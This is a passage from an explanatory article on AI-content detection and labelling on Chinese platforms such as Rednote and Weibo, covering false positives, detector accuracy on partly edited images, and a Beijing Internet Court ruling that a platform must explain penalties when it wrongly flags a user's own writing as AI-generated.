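Mistakes are most likely where metadata is missing and a platform has to guess. Rednote receives more than 9 million posts a day. If people wrote 8 million of them without AI, a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of those would mislabel 80,000 posts a day. OCPL reports that Rednote and Weibo users often complain of such errors, and that some digital artists livestream their work to prove they made it. Pictures partly edited with AI are especially hard to classify. OCPL cites commercial detectors that scored 91% on fully AI-made images but 55% when AI had changed only part of a real one.

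In November 2026, 央广网, the website of China's national radio, reported that a platform had classified a user's own writing as unlabelled AI content. The platform hid the text and barred the user, surnamed Tang, from posting. Tang's appeal failed and the case went to the Beijing Internet Court, where the platform argued that its detection method was a trade secret. The court held that platforms may check for AI content but must give a reasonable explanation for a penalty. It also considered drafts an unrealistic expectation for spontaneous writing. It ordered the platform to restore the text and delete the violation from Tang's record.

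The labelling measures had not required that penalty. When a platform suspects that content without metadata or a declaration is AI-generated, they call for a notice saying so, which does less harm if the platform is wrong. Hiding posts and suspending accounts are the platforms' own sanctions, and regulators' campaigns encourage them. The ruling makes these sanctions harder to defend when they rest on a classifier alone. A platform that finds a provider's name in the metadata can easily explain its decision, but pasted text like Tang's has no metadata.
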